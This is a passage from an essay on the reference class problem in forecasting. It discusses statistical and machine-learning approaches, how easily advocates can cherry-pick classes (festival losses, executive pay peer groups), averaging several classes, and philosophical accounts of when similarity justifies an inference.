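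Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, but argues that a court only has to decide which of the two sides has proposed the better class. This improves on leaving the choice to a jury's intuition, which can reject a silly class but helps little when both classes sound reasonable.

However, the criterion can only compare classes on recorded cases. All 117 smugglers had been caught, but the court wanted to know about seven trips on which Shonubi was not caught. If officers find large loads more easily than small ones, every class drawn from arrests will give too high an estimate, and comparing the classes with one another won't reveal the error.

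The mathematician James Franklin recommends a simpler method in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), which is to find the features correlated with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. A driver at an intersection, for example, should pay attention to the color of the traffic light but not to the color of the car ahead. Franklin accepts that people sometimes know which features are relevant before looking at the data, and thinks courts should subject such claims to cross-examination. If too few cases share all the relevant features, the forecaster faces the same difficulty as in the example of John Smith in Madeira, which Franklin calls "unsolved".

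### Neural networks

Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes remove the need to choose between a narrow reference class and a reliable one. These networks pass data through many layers of simple units. Training adjusts the weights, the strengths of the connections between units, to reduce errors on a set of examples.

Buchholz starts from the idea that each recorded feature narrows the reference class. A photograph may have more pixels than there are photographs in the dataset, so a model that uses every pixel is working with a very narrow class. Older statistical methods would overfit with so many features. A neural network's error on new examples also rises as the network becomes large enough to fit the training examples exactly, but it often falls again if the network becomes larger still. One explanation is that the usual training method tends to find solutions with small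 weights, in which many features have little or no effect. Buchholz concludes that such a network can end up using all the features that help prediction and no others, as a good reference class should.

He limits this conclusion to settings with a lot of data. It doesn't apply when training settles on a poor solution, or when tiny changes to the input can fool the network. The argument also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples.

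Even within those limits, accurate prediction doesn't show that a network has found the right class for an individual. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosopher Alexander Tolbert object that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same case, when they should agree if each had found the one suitable class.

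### How two models can correct each other

Roth and Tolbert have a different reason for optimism. They think that people who make many predictions can use the disagreements between models to improve them. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both are right on average for every class the hospital has checked, such as men, women and people over seventy, but they often give different chances for the same patient. The hospital can then take the following steps:

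1. Find the patients for whom the predictions differ by more than some margin, such as five percentage points.
2. Divide them into those for whom the first model's prediction is higher and those for whom the second model's is, and take the larger group.
3. Compare both models' average predictions with the share of that group who returned. If the averages are 30% and 50%, at least one must be wrong by ten points or more, whatever the true share is.
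4. Correct the models. If 45% returned, add 15 points to the first model's predictions for this group and subtract 5 from the second's.
5. Repeat until the predictions differ by more than five points for no more than 5% of patients.

The hospital's corrections have to end eventually, because each one reduces a model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero. In this example, the first model's error within the group falls by 0.15², or 0.0225. If the models start with an error of 0.1 or less, Roth and Tolbert put the limit at about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients, ignoring constant factors. The number of patients doesn't depend on how many features the records contain.

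The procedure gives the hospital a reference class that nobody had to defend as natural. The patients in it may have nothing in common except that the two models disagree about them, yet their outcomes show that at least one model is wrong. The hospital can't keep using both models as equally good accounts of the evidence while they differ widely about many patients.

The problem remains for a single patient, who may be among the 5% on whom the models still differ. Even if the models agree about the patient, both may be wrong, because the hospital can check averages over groups but not one person's probability. Agreement also depends on which models the hospital starts with. Two models that give every patient the overall rate agree perfectly, and the hospital would need a third, more informative model to detect the differences between patients that they miss.

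Roth and Tolbert illustrate the individual problem with Alfred, one of 1,000 people at a rodeo. Only ten people paid to get in, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he didn't pay seems to be 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a Scout or a Canadian. These particular figures, however, show that he did pay. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so Alfred must have been counted in both groups. If twenty people had paid, the figures wouldn't show whether he did.

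### Letting a computer group the projects

In public works, forecasters have far fewer cases. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) sets out the standard procedure for a city planning a subway and leaves the choice of comparable projects to "statistical and other analyses". Some researchers have tried to make that choice less subjective with clustering, in which a computer groups cases by their features.

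In *The C-BA method* (2025), Mariani, Cellerino and colleagues clustered 90 projects that had each cost more than a billion dollars, using an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm places a center for each. It assigns every project to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its projects, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing.

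The analysts made several choices in this process. Fifteen experienced managers proposed the projects. The team listed 18 variables and used seven, leaving out the industry, the region and the type of owner. They chose five groups because adding more made the clusters only slightly tighter. But a second measure, which compares how close projects are to their own group with how close they are to the next one, was highest with two groups.

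Five of the seven variables, including the cost overrun and the delay, are known only when a project ends. One resulting group contains projects that went far over budget. The group describes past projects accurately, but a planner would have to know whether a new project will overrun before using the group to forecast an overrun. Mariani and colleagues also grouped the projects by two variables known at the start, the budget and its size relative to the national economy. In their example, a project from one of these starting groups could end up in four of the five final groups. They linked the starting and final groups using artificially generated data for the halfway stage, and left trials in real organizations to future research.

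A study of US mass transit projects grouped them by features such as track length, number of stations, proportion underground and rolling stock, without using cost or schedule outcomes. Its author described the study in *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (AI IQ Blog, May 2026). Changing the groups changed the uplifts that planners would add to their budgets, although the post doesn't give figures. The author recommends that planners justify their definition of similarity, try alternatives and report how much the forecast changes.

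Both studies still depend on the analyst's judgment. The algorithm finds projects that are close together on the features it receives, but someone has to supply those features and decide how to scale them. More importantly, in the test on company sales, Theising and colleagues checked their classes against later outcomes, whereas a measure of how tightly projects cluster does not show whether the groups predict overruns.

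### Why data alone are not enough

Even a forecaster with unlimited data on past cases needs some assumption about how they relate to new ones. Suppose we describe projects by three yes-or-no features: whether the technology is new, whether the owner is public and whether the contractor is experienced. There are eight possible combinations. We have seen thousands of projects with seven of them, and projects with the same combination were either all late or all on time. Exactly two ways of assigning results to all eight combinations fit what we have seen, one with the eighth late and one with it on time. We can't find out which is right by collecting more projects of the first seven kinds.

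The no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996, generalizes this. Averaged over every possible relation between features and outcomes, all learning methods do no better than random guessing on combinations of features they haven't seen. Like Watanabe's theorem, this result depends on treating all the possibilities alike, which we don't have to do. Theising and colleagues assume that firms with similar margins have similar prospects, and the networks that Buchholz describes tend toward simple solutions. Such assumptions can be reasonable, and their success on past sales or images is evidence for using them on others of the same kind. But they have to come from somewhere other than the cases we use them to interpret.

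### What unprecedented events lack

A forecaster needs many cases with known outcomes to learn a similarity measure. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum for a reference class. That may be enough to estimate an average overrun, but it is far too few to find out which features matter. Suppose 40% of projects fail and some feature changes the chance of failure by ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary significance test, we need about 370 projects with the feature and 370 without it.

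Trying many features on a small sample makes matters worse. If we test 27 irrelevant and unrelated features at the usual 5% level, there is a 75% chance that at least one will look important. This was not a great danger with 300,000 observations of company sales, but it would be with Davidson's 11 technologies or the only three speed-ups in Hanson's growth modes.

The relation between features and outcomes also has to be stable. Theising and colleagues explicitly assume that the market works in much the same way over time. With seventy years of records, they could check how well that assumption had held. Forecasters who extend trends in AI have only a few years of measurements.

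Finally, the new case should fall within the range of the old ones. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) holds that reference class forecasting doesn't apply to nuclear plants if their designs are radically different. An unprecedented event falls outside the range in whatever way it is unprecedented. For example, no past technology could do research on its own successor, so records of past technologies can't show how much that ability matters.

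The study Hanson proposed in 2005, of past predictions about unprecedented things, would at least supply more cases. It might show that predictions backed by detailed engineering come true more often than visions do. But applying the results to AI would still require assuming that whatever made earlier predictions fail or succeed works the same way for AI.

Roth and Tolbert's procedure doesn't help with one such event either. If one model gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 and another gives 60%, forecasters will see only one outcome, and only once someone builds AGI or the deadline passes. They could compare the models' records on other questions about technology, but they would first have to decide which questions are similar enough to this one.

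An event can be unprecedented in one respect and ordinary in another. A company may plan a data center to train a kind of AI that has never existed. It can still learn from hundreds of earlier data centers whether grid connections or cooling systems cause longer delays, and use that to forecast when the building will be finished.

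## How easily can a class be chosen to give a wanted answer?

When past outcomes can't show which features matter, forecasters have to choose a class by judgment, and people who want a particular answer can look for a class that gives it. Yudkowsky suspected as early as 2005 that people do this. An advocate who has to pick from large, ready-made classes often can't find one with an extreme base rate. Deciding case by case what belongs in the class gives an advocate much more freedom, and the result still looks like a statistic.

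### Twenty classes and twenty precedents

Suppose an event happens in 20% of cases, and an advocate wants to show that it happens at least half the time. The advocate may pick one of 20 classes that other people compiled, each with ten cases, and all the cases are independent. The chance that the event happened in five or more of the ten cases in any one class is

Σ C(10,k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10

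where C(10,k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of ten. This comes to 3.3%. The chance that all 20 classes fall short is 0.967^20, or about 51%, so the advocate has about a 49% chance of finding at least one that will do.

Someone who argues from a single precedent needs only one case in which the event happened. If the event happens in 20% of cases, the chance that 20 independent precedents include no such case is 0.8^20, or about 1%, so they will almost certainly find one.

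| What the advocate picks from | Chance that any one shows a rate of 50% or more | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| Single precedents | 20% | 99% |
| Classes of ten cases | 3.3% | 49% |
| Classes of 40 cases | 0.002% | 0.04% |

Large classes therefore protect well against this kind of selection, but classes of ten protect less than the 49% suggests, because an advocate often needs only a smaller exaggeration. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 20 classes shows a rate of 40% or more, double the true rate. An opponent who wants the event to look impossible has a 90% chance of finding a class in which it never happened. The two could then play reference class tennis with rates of 40% and 0%, although the classes differ only by luck.

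Real classes also differ for other reasons. However many rail and information technology projects researchers added, the planners of the railway signaling system could still pick whichever type's average overrun they preferred. But if the 20 classes share most of their cases, their rates will be close together, and the advocate will have less to choose from.

### Assembling a class case by case

The protection largely disappears if the advocate can decide which cases go into the class. Suppose a town wants to know whether a proposed outdoor music festival by the sea, run by an experienced organizer, will lose money. The town has records of ten earlier festivals, two of which lost money.

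| Festival | Outdoors? | By the sea? | Experienced organizer? | Made a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 9 | No | No | No | No |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An opponent of the festival can say that two of the four outdoor festivals by the sea lost money. A supporter can say that none of the six festivals with an experienced organizer did. Both statements are true, and the new festival belongs to both classes. An advocate can use or ignore each of the three recorded features, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to define a class that includes the new festival, and with ten features there would be 1,024.

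An advocate who doesn't have to state a rule has even more freedom. The opponent could list festivals 1, 2 and 5 as "comparable events" and report a loss rate of 67%. This would sound more careful than pointing to festival 1 alone, even though the opponent would have chosen all three to get that answer.

Sometimes the definition of a class already includes the wanted answer. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of lecture notes on forecasting, describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the presidency in 2016. The article put him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No such candidate had ever won, so the base rate was 0%, which the article raised to 3% because Trump was polling well. But anyone who had won would presumably not have been included in the class.

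### How companies choose their peers

Boards of directors face a similar temptation when they set a chief executive's pay. They usually compare it with pay at a "peer group" of similar companies, and they can look up what those companies pay their chief executives before choosing the group. In August 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, ordered companies to name their peers. Most had already picked their groups for that year, so researchers could compare choices made before and after the order.

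Faulkender and Yang (2012), in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism*, matched each chosen peer with a company that the board had left out but that was about as likely to be a peer, based on industry, size, performance and other features. On average, chief executives at the chosen companies earned $1.3 million (14%) more in 2006 and $1.6 million (17%) more in 2009. Boards had been adding companies that paid their chief executives more than similar companies they could have added.

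de Vaan and DiPrete, in *Impression Management and the Biasing of Executive Pay Benchmarks*, used a fixed rule for comparison. For each of 1,443 companies, they took others in the same industry whose revenue and market value were between half and twice the company's own, and drew peer groups from them at random. Pay in the groups that boards had actually named was higher by between 25% and nearly 40%, depending on which point of the pay distribution they compared. They also explain why such a group can look legitimate. If 40 companies meet the usual criteria and the board needs only 15, it can take the 15 that pay most, and each will be a reasonable peer.

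Another explanation is that boards choose well-paid peers because their own chief executive has talents that outsiders can't measure. de Vaan and DiPrete tested this by also matching companies on an estimate of managerial ability, and the gap remained. Less able chief executives tended to have more biased peer groups. The estimate is only a proxy for ability, so these results make the talent explanation less likely but don't rule it out. The bias has limits, since a group with implausible members would attract criticism. Commenting on earlier results, Faulkender told the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2009) that he and Yang had found gaming, "but it could be much more egregious".

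### Restraints on the choice

One restraint is to use a class that someone else compiled for another purpose. Actuaries who publish death rates for American men of 78 have no stake in whether a particular president will finish his term. Hanson, quoted in Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment*, similarly prefers categories "found useful by a substantial intellectual community working on related problems". A forecaster who uses such a class can't add or drop cases, but can still choose which ready-made class to use and adjust the figure afterward. In an example about Joe Biden, *Base Rates and Reference Classes* starts with a 15% chance of death over three years and lowers it to 10.5% because he is richer than most men his age. That is sensible, but another forecaster might have adjusted for the stress of the job. A class compiled for another purpose may also leave out the features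 that matter most to the forecast.

A forecaster can also fix the rule for membership before looking at outcomes. Only one of the eight definitions for the town's festival gives a loss rate as high as 50%, so an opponent who had to choose without seeing the accounts would have a one in eight chance of picking it at random. The opponent would also have to declare every rule in advance, because someone who tries eight rules and reports only the most favorable can still get the answer they want. For famous events, it is usually too late to set the rule before knowing the outcome. Anyone who might define "technological revolution", for example, already knows how the industrial revolution turned out.

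People who don't know the outcomes could rate how similar the cases are. For example, the town could describe the ten festivals to strangers, without showing them the accounts, and ask for the four most like the new one. If similarity had nothing to do with losses, the strangers would include both loss-making festivals about 13% of the time, while an opponent who had seen the accounts could include them every time. Blind rating removes the temptation to favor convenient cases, but raters may still give weight to irrelevant features, and whoever writes the descriptions decides which features they see. The moviegoers in Lovallo's film study may well have known which of the earlier films were hits, but they had the advantage of having no reason to want a particular forecast.

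Reporting the answer for several definitions shows readers how much the choice of definition changes the answer, though it doesn't stop anyone from preferring one. For the festival, all four definitions that include the organizer's experience give 0%, and the four that leave it out give 20%, 33%, 33% and 50%. So the town should find out whether organizers' experience prevents losses or whether festivals 1 and 2 were unlucky.

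Research on executive pay suggests that disclosing only the chosen class does little to stop people from picking one that gives the answer they want. Companies had to name their peers, but investors had to work out for themselves which equally suitable companies were missing. Faulkender and Yang did so with a statistical model and data on 900 companies, which few shareholders would attempt.

### Comparing several classes

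Kahneman recommended using more than one class. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, he said the class had been fairly obvious for his curriculum team, but that a film could belong with the director's other films or with films of the same genre. He deferred to Flyvbjerg as the expert and thought Flyvbjerg would probably say, "Pick more than one reference class to which this problem belongs." The forecast is probably about right if the classes give similar answers, but the forecaster needs to think more if they don't.

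In November 2021, three reference classes gave similar estimates of the chance that Biden would still be president three years later. Presidents had completed 49 of 58 terms, or 84%. Leaving out the five terms in which the president had already left office by the same point gave 49 of 53, or 92%. The death rate for men of Biden's age gave 85%. An advocate choosing among these classes could move the forecast by only eight points. But the first two classes contain the same 49 completed terms, so their agreement adds little. The death rate comes from different people, so its agreement is more informative, although it leaves out resignation and assassination.

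Kahneman's advice is less specific when classes disagree, because he doesn't say what to think about. In *Multitudinous outside views*, a LessWrong post from August 2020, the superforecaster David Manheim considered such cases, including the price of Tesla stock six months later. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year, but it had since reached $1,800. The classes of all stocks and of car makers' stocks seemed even worse. Few stocks had risen ninefold in a year, and those were very different from Tesla. He really wanted the market's own opinion, which he could infer from the prices of options, contracts to buy or sell the stock at a set price on a later date.

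Manheim concluded that "models induce reference classes", meaning that forecasters need some account of how the world works before they can tell which cases are comparable. A demographer and a political scientist would put the same dictator in different classes when estimating how long he will live. Manheim recommended consulting several models, but one reader replied that this didn't solve the problem and offered $100 to anyone who could solve it by the end of the following year.

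Another reader thought a good combination of the classes would do better than a plain average, because some classes apply less well, depend on fragile assumptions or largely repeat others. Yet another pointed out that nobody has a full list of classes to weight, and so recommended being less certain of the weights. A market with N stocks has 2^N possible groups, even before anyone chooses a period, and forecasters consider only the few that their experience brings to mind.

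Manheim replied that weights were better than nothing but didn't really solve the problem. If stock prices move in a random walk, with each change independent of the last, the forecaster should ask how much such prices usually vary instead of comparing past prices. The choice of stocks then matters much less. He recalled that other superforecasters had built models from historical prices, and he had easily beaten them by copying the forecast implied by option prices. This is good advice for stocks, which have a well-tested model and market prices that imply a new forecast every day. Forecasters have neither for the effects of AI, on which he expected a dozen researchers to suggest at least a dozen further classes.

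### Averaging three classes

Suppose the town can't decide between classes and averages three of them: outdoor festivals by the sea, festivals with experienced organizers, and all ten festivals. The forecast then depends on how much weight the town gives each class.

| Class | Loss rate | Equal weights | More weight on setting | More weight on organizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors and by the sea | 50% | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
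| Experienced organizer | 0% | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| All ten | 20% | 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Forecast** | | 23% | 34% | 14% |

Someone who gives the first class more weight thinks the new festival resembles its members in the way that matters. Choosing which classes to list involves the same kind of judgment. The forecast is 35% if the town leaves out the class for organizers and weights the other two equally, but 10% if it leaves out the class for seaside festivals instead.

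Averaging classes is the same calculation as similarity-based forecasting, so the town has used a similarity measure without stating one. A class with weight w and n members gives each member a weight of w/n, and a festival's total weight is the sum of what it gets from every class it belongs to. If the three classes are weighted equally, festivals 3 and 10, which are in all three, get 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/10), or 0.17 each. Festivals 5 and 9 get only 0.03 each. Festivals 1 and 2, which lost money, get 0.12 each, and their unrounded weights add up to the forecast of 0.23.

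The LessWrong post *Combining forecasts* sets out a more careful way to choose weights. Its example is whether the memoir *Will*, the previous week's top seller, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books the next week. Four classes of earlier bestsellers gave rates of 33%, 20%, 25% and 50%, from 15, 5, 4 and 2 observations. The method weights each class by 1/v, where

v = σ² + r(1 − r)/(N − 1)

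Here r is the rate in the class, N is the number of observations, and σ is how far the class's true rate is likely to be from the true chance for this book. The second term allows for small samples, so the class with two observations gets only about 5% of the total weight, although it was the most similar to *Will*. The forecaster thought the first class was likely to give too low a rate, and after a correction for this the forecast was 34%. The formula handles sample size well, but σ and the correction came from the forecaster's intuition about how similar the classes were. A colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while and that readers had liked this one, and gave a chance well above 50%. The book did stay in the top three. This was only one book, but the colleague's extra comparison changed the forecast far more than the weights did.

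### Why averaging can still help

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* explains that the squared error of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the separate forecasts' squared errors, even if nobody knows which forecast is best. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curved functions. If the town's festival loses money, the three classes' forecasts of 50%, 0% and 20% have squared errors of 0.25, 1 and 0.64, which average 0.63. The equal-weight forecast of 23% has a squared error of 0.59. If the festival doesn't lose money, the separate squared errors average 0.10, and the equal-weight forecast's is 0.05. The improvement is about 0.04 either way, because it equals the variance of the three forecasts. Averaging therefore helps most when the classes disagree most, which is also when choosing a single class is riskiest.

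The guarantee compares the average with a class picked at random, so a forecaster who could identify the best class would do better to use it. Averaging also doesn't correct an error that all the classes share. If every earlier festival took place in a boom, every class will make losses look too rare. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also report a test with students' forecasts, in which the mean forecast beat 68% of the students on one question and 92% over five questions. Students who work separately may make more varied mistakes than one forecaster who thinks of several classes, so averaging classes may help less than averaging students' forecasts.

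Averaging also limits what an advocate can gain from one convenient class. If five classes each show a rate of 20% and an advocate replaces one with a class that shows 50%, the average rises only to 26%, and the median stays at 20%. The advocate could get around this by proposing several versions of the same class, such as seaside festivals, beach festivals and festivals in coastal towns. *Combining forecasts* recommends giving a class less weight when it largely repeats another, which would reduce the effect of these copies, but somebody still has to judge how much repetition justifies a lower weight.

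## Does relying on similarity make the outside view no more neutral than a single precedent?

An outside view and a single precedent both require someone to judge which past cases resemble the new one. That does not by itself make them equally open to opinion, because a poor or self-serving judgment can change some forecasts far more than others. The critics have a better argument on a related point. When past outcomes don't show which features matter, forecasters usually choose a class using the same kind of beliefs about causes that an inside view relies on.

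### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. An outside view requires a reference class.
2. Choosing a reference class requires a judgment about which past cases resemble the new one in the ways that matter.
3. For most events that people want to forecast, no neutral measure of similarity can settle that judgment.
4. Reasoning from a single precedent requires a judgment of the same kind.
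5. Two methods that rely on the same kind of judgment are equally neutral.
6. The outside view is therefore no more neutral than a single precedent.

The first four premises are sound, with small exceptions. Kahneman and Lovallo included similarity in their definition of the outside view. Goodman and Watanabe gave good reasons to doubt that a neutral measure of similarity exists, although chemists come close to having one when they predict the melting point of pure gallium. People who argue from a precedent may know a lot about why it turned out as it did, but they still have to decide that the new case is like it.

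The fifth premise is the weak one. A pollster who telephones 1,000 households and a reporter who interviews one taxi driver both have to choose whom to ask. The pollster can choose badly, for instance by calling only on weekday mornings, when many people are at work. But few people would conclude that the poll is no better a guide to the election than the taxi driver.

The outside view and a single precedent both require judgments of similarity, but a mistaken judgment can affect them by different amounts. If a forecaster wrongly includes one project in a class of 40, the base rate changes by at most 2.5 percentage points. If the forecaster relies on one precedent and picks the wrong one, the forecast can change from 0% to 100%. But a large class doesn't reduce the effect of a mistake about which feature matters, because that mistake affects every case in the class. Even with thousands of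 past projects, the planners of the railway signaling system would still have to choose between the average overrun for rail and the higher one for information technology.

Critics could replace the fifth premise with the more cautious claim that two methods are equally neutral if a biased person could shift the answer equally far with either. Their conclusion would then hold for some outside views, such as one based on three festivals that an opponent picked after seeing the accounts, but not for one based on a complete register of railways that somebody else compiled.

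### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who disagree about whether the outside view is neutral may mean different things by "neutral". One possible meaning is that the method requires no judgment of similarity. The outside view isn't neutral in this sense, because choosing a reference class requires such a judgment, and anyone who presents a base rate as a bare fact about the new case is mistaken. But relying on a single precedent requires a judgment of similarity too, so this is no reason to prefer a precedent.

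"Neutral" can also mean fair between the parties to a dispute. Suppose a city and a builder disagree about how long a new tram line will take. Before looking at any results, they agree to base the estimate on every tram line that opened in the country after 2000. This judgment of similarity may be poor, but neither side made it to get a particular answer. The argument doesn't show that outside views are unfair. They become unfair when one side chooses the class after seeing the outcomes, and they can't settle the dispute when the sides won't agree on a class, as in reference class tennis.

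A single precedent can be fair in the same way. Courts have to follow earlier decisions in relevantly similar cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this lets people predict what a court will do and limits arbitrary decisions. A litigant can't swap an awkward precedent for another. There is still a lot of room to argue about how general the earlier ruling was, and judges who come to think it was wrong can restrict it to the facts of the original case. Fairness seems to depend more on who chooses the comparison, and when, than on how many cases it includes.

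Finally, people may call a method neutral because it tends to correct a known error, such as planners' optimism. The skeptic Phaecrinon, in *The Outside View's Domain*, grants that outside views are superior when many people have attempted the same kind of task, nobody can calculate the details precisely, and people usually expect too much. The argument from similarity does not remove this advantage. Even if a planner chooses a mediocre class, the past projects in it ran into delays that the planner didn't imagine, and the studies of public works suggest that a mediocre class is often good enough.

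A single precedent can also correct some optimism. The Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days early would have predicted better by using the date they finished their last essay. But they had little choice about which essay to use, whereas a planner who can pick any past project may pick one that went unusually well. Whether forecasters use a class or a precedent, they can correct a bias only if they know its direction. They know it for railways, but people still argue about whether most forecasters expect too much or too little of AI.

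### Whether the argument proves too much

Defenders of the outside view can reply that inside views rely on similarity too, so if this is a fault, it is a fault in both. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Plato points out that the engineers who landed a craft on the Moon assumed every screw would behave as screws always had.

Hume made the classic statement of this point in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), where he wrote that "all arguments from experience are founded on the similarity" we discover among natural objects. Bread has nourished us before, so we expect a loaf of the same color and texture to nourish us again. But we can't see what in bread nourishes us, and we can suppose without contradiction that something falls from the clouds, looks exactly like snow, and tastes of salt or feels like fire. The fact that similar things have behaved similarly in the past helps only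 if we assume that the future will resemble the past, which is what we were trying to prove.

A causal model also depends on judgments of similarity, because we learn about causes from experience. Hume thought that Adam, however well he reasoned, could not have told from the clarity and fluidity of water that it would drown him. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand needs a figure for the strength of steel, and that figure comes from tests on other pieces of steel.

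This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the outside view for relying on similarity and then offers an inside view instead. It is less effective against critics who claim only that a class and a precedent are equally neutral, since they can agree with Hume that all these inferences rely on similarity and say that none is more neutral than another. But then the chemist's prediction about gallium is no more neutral than Plato's argument that souls survive death. Hume didn't think we should treat all such inferences alike, and said that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. If some judgments of similarity are better than others, the fact that a class and a precedent both need one may not make them equally neutral.

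The objection doesn't show that any particular class is a good one. Phaecrinon agrees that engineers rely on past screws and says nobody thinks inside views come from nothing, but he argues that engineers understand their parts very precisely and can often predict the result. A bolt resembles other bolts of its grade in whatever affects its strength, and no one proposes a rival class for it. An engineer's forecast may require hundreds of such comparisons, but hardly anyone disputes them, whereas many people dispute the single comparison that puts AI in the same class as farming. Phaecrinon admits that when engineers don't understand the parts well, they will usually understand the whole even less.

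Plato suggests trusting inside views only where they have a record of success. This seems sensible, but we would have to decide which earlier forecasts resemble the present one. The Stanford encyclopedia describes the same difficulty in physics. Some physicists have guessed new equations by purely mathematical analogy with old ones, and one defense of this strategy is that similar strategies have worked before. But according to the encyclopedia, nobody has managed to say what makes a strategy similar to the successful ones.

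### What makes a feature relevant

If some judgments of similarity are better than others, there should be some way to justify calling a feature relevant. Hesse offered one in 1966 by setting three requirements for a good analogy in science. The two cases must share observable properties. Those properties must be causally connected with the one we want to predict. And we must not know of any difference between the cases in the properties and causes essential to that connection.

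The causal requirement seems too strict in some cases and too lax in others. Benjamin Franklin knew of no causal link between the color or smell of lightning and its attraction to sharp points, yet his argument was a good reason to run the experiment. Norton points out in *The Material Theory of Induction* that living underwater is causally connected with having gills, but anyone who infers from this that whales have gills is wrong.

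Davies and Russell, two computer scientists who wanted machines to draw only justified analogies, made a more exact proposal in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987). They imagined that John and Bob own the same model of 1982 Ford Mustang, both in good condition. If John's is worth $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's is red, we can't infer that Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both arguments, so the amount of similarity can't explain why only the argument about value is good.

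Davies and Russell's explanation is that we know a determination rule for price, but not for color. In its simplest form, the rule that property P determines property Q is

(everything with P has Q) or (nothing with P has Q)

More generally, if F stands for a car's make, model, engine, year and condition, and G for its value, then any two cars with the same F have the same G. The rule doesn't specify the value, so we have to look at one car, but we don't need to look at a second. Another of their rules is that nationality determines native language, "with a few exceptions". A traveler who knows nothing about Portugal can therefore learn what its people speak by listening to one of them. Nationality doesn't determine favorite food, so the traveler couldn't learn the next person's favorite even after listening to a thousand.

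A single precedent is as good as a large class when the features that define the class determine the outcome. Every member then has the same outcome, so the base rate is either 0% or 100%. A 40% failure rate among curriculum teams therefore shows that starting a curriculum from nothing doesn't determine whether a team fails. Most classes that forecasters use have rates between 0% and 100%, so a determination rule can't justify predicting that a new case will turn out like one member of the class.

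People also draw good analogies without knowing any such rule. The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of Schaumann, a pharmacologist who in 1934 was testing synthetic drugs to relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He guessed it would relieve pain as morphine does, and later tests on animals and people showed he was right. Nobody knew everything that determines whether a drug relieves pain, and finding out would have been at least as hard as defending the guess.

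Bartha's account is less demanding, because the connection an advocate has to explain between the past case's features and its outcome can be causal, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. A critic then looks for a reason why it might fail in the new case. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, which suggests that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Bartha would have the advocate write out the proof for rectangles, so that the critic can check whether it uses anything that is missing in three dimensions. Counting the ways rectangles resemble boxes would be pointless. If an analogy survives this examination, its conclusion is worth taking seriously, but a forecaster usually also needs to say how probable an outcome is.

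Norton doubts that general criteria can license inferences from similarity. On his material theory, a fact about the particular domain licenses each inference. In 1610 Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon that grew until they joined the bright part, and he inferred that they were mountain peaks catching the sun. Norton thinks this inference worked because sunlight travels in straight lines and casts shadows on the moon as it does elsewhere. On this view, the earth was only a convenient comparison, and Galileo could have used a face turning toward a lantern instead. In Norton's words, the inference depended on "subsumption of the moon into a larger class of illuminated bodies". If he is right, a good precedent works because it and the new case both belong to a class whose members behave alike in the relevant way.

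He also describes how engineers investigate such facts. Measuring how fast a fluid in a pipe loses heat is difficult, but measuring friction is fairly easy, and under the Reynolds analogy the two are proportional. To see how far to trust the analogy, engineers measured both rather than counting the similarities between heat and friction. They found that it works roughly for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

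Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists, but objects that the fact that licenses an analogy is often what people hope to learn from it. In the heat pump example discussed earlier, we could safely use the record of solar panels if we already knew that the same things make households buy both, but that is the main thing in dispute. Norton's theory is useful to engineers who can take measurements, but much less useful to forecasters who have to decide before the event.

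### Whether an outside view depends on an inside view

These philosophers all think that resemblance alone isn't enough without some knowledge of how the shared features are connected with the outcome. Forecasters with thousands of past outcomes can estimate the connection statistically, as Theising and colleagues did for company sales. Others have to rely on a belief about what causes the outcome, as Venn did when he ranked lungs above birthplace. Their outside view depends partly on an inside view, so they can't recommend it as a way to avoid causal reasoning altogether.

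The best reply is that a forecaster may know enough to choose a class without knowing enough to model the case. As Davies and Russell observe, no theory comes close to predicting a language's grammar and vocabulary from facts about the nation that speaks it, yet we know that nationality determines most people's native language. Similarly, the city planning a tram line may have good reason to think that digging up old streets causes delays, and so compare itself with other old cities, without being able to predict which pipes the workers will hit.

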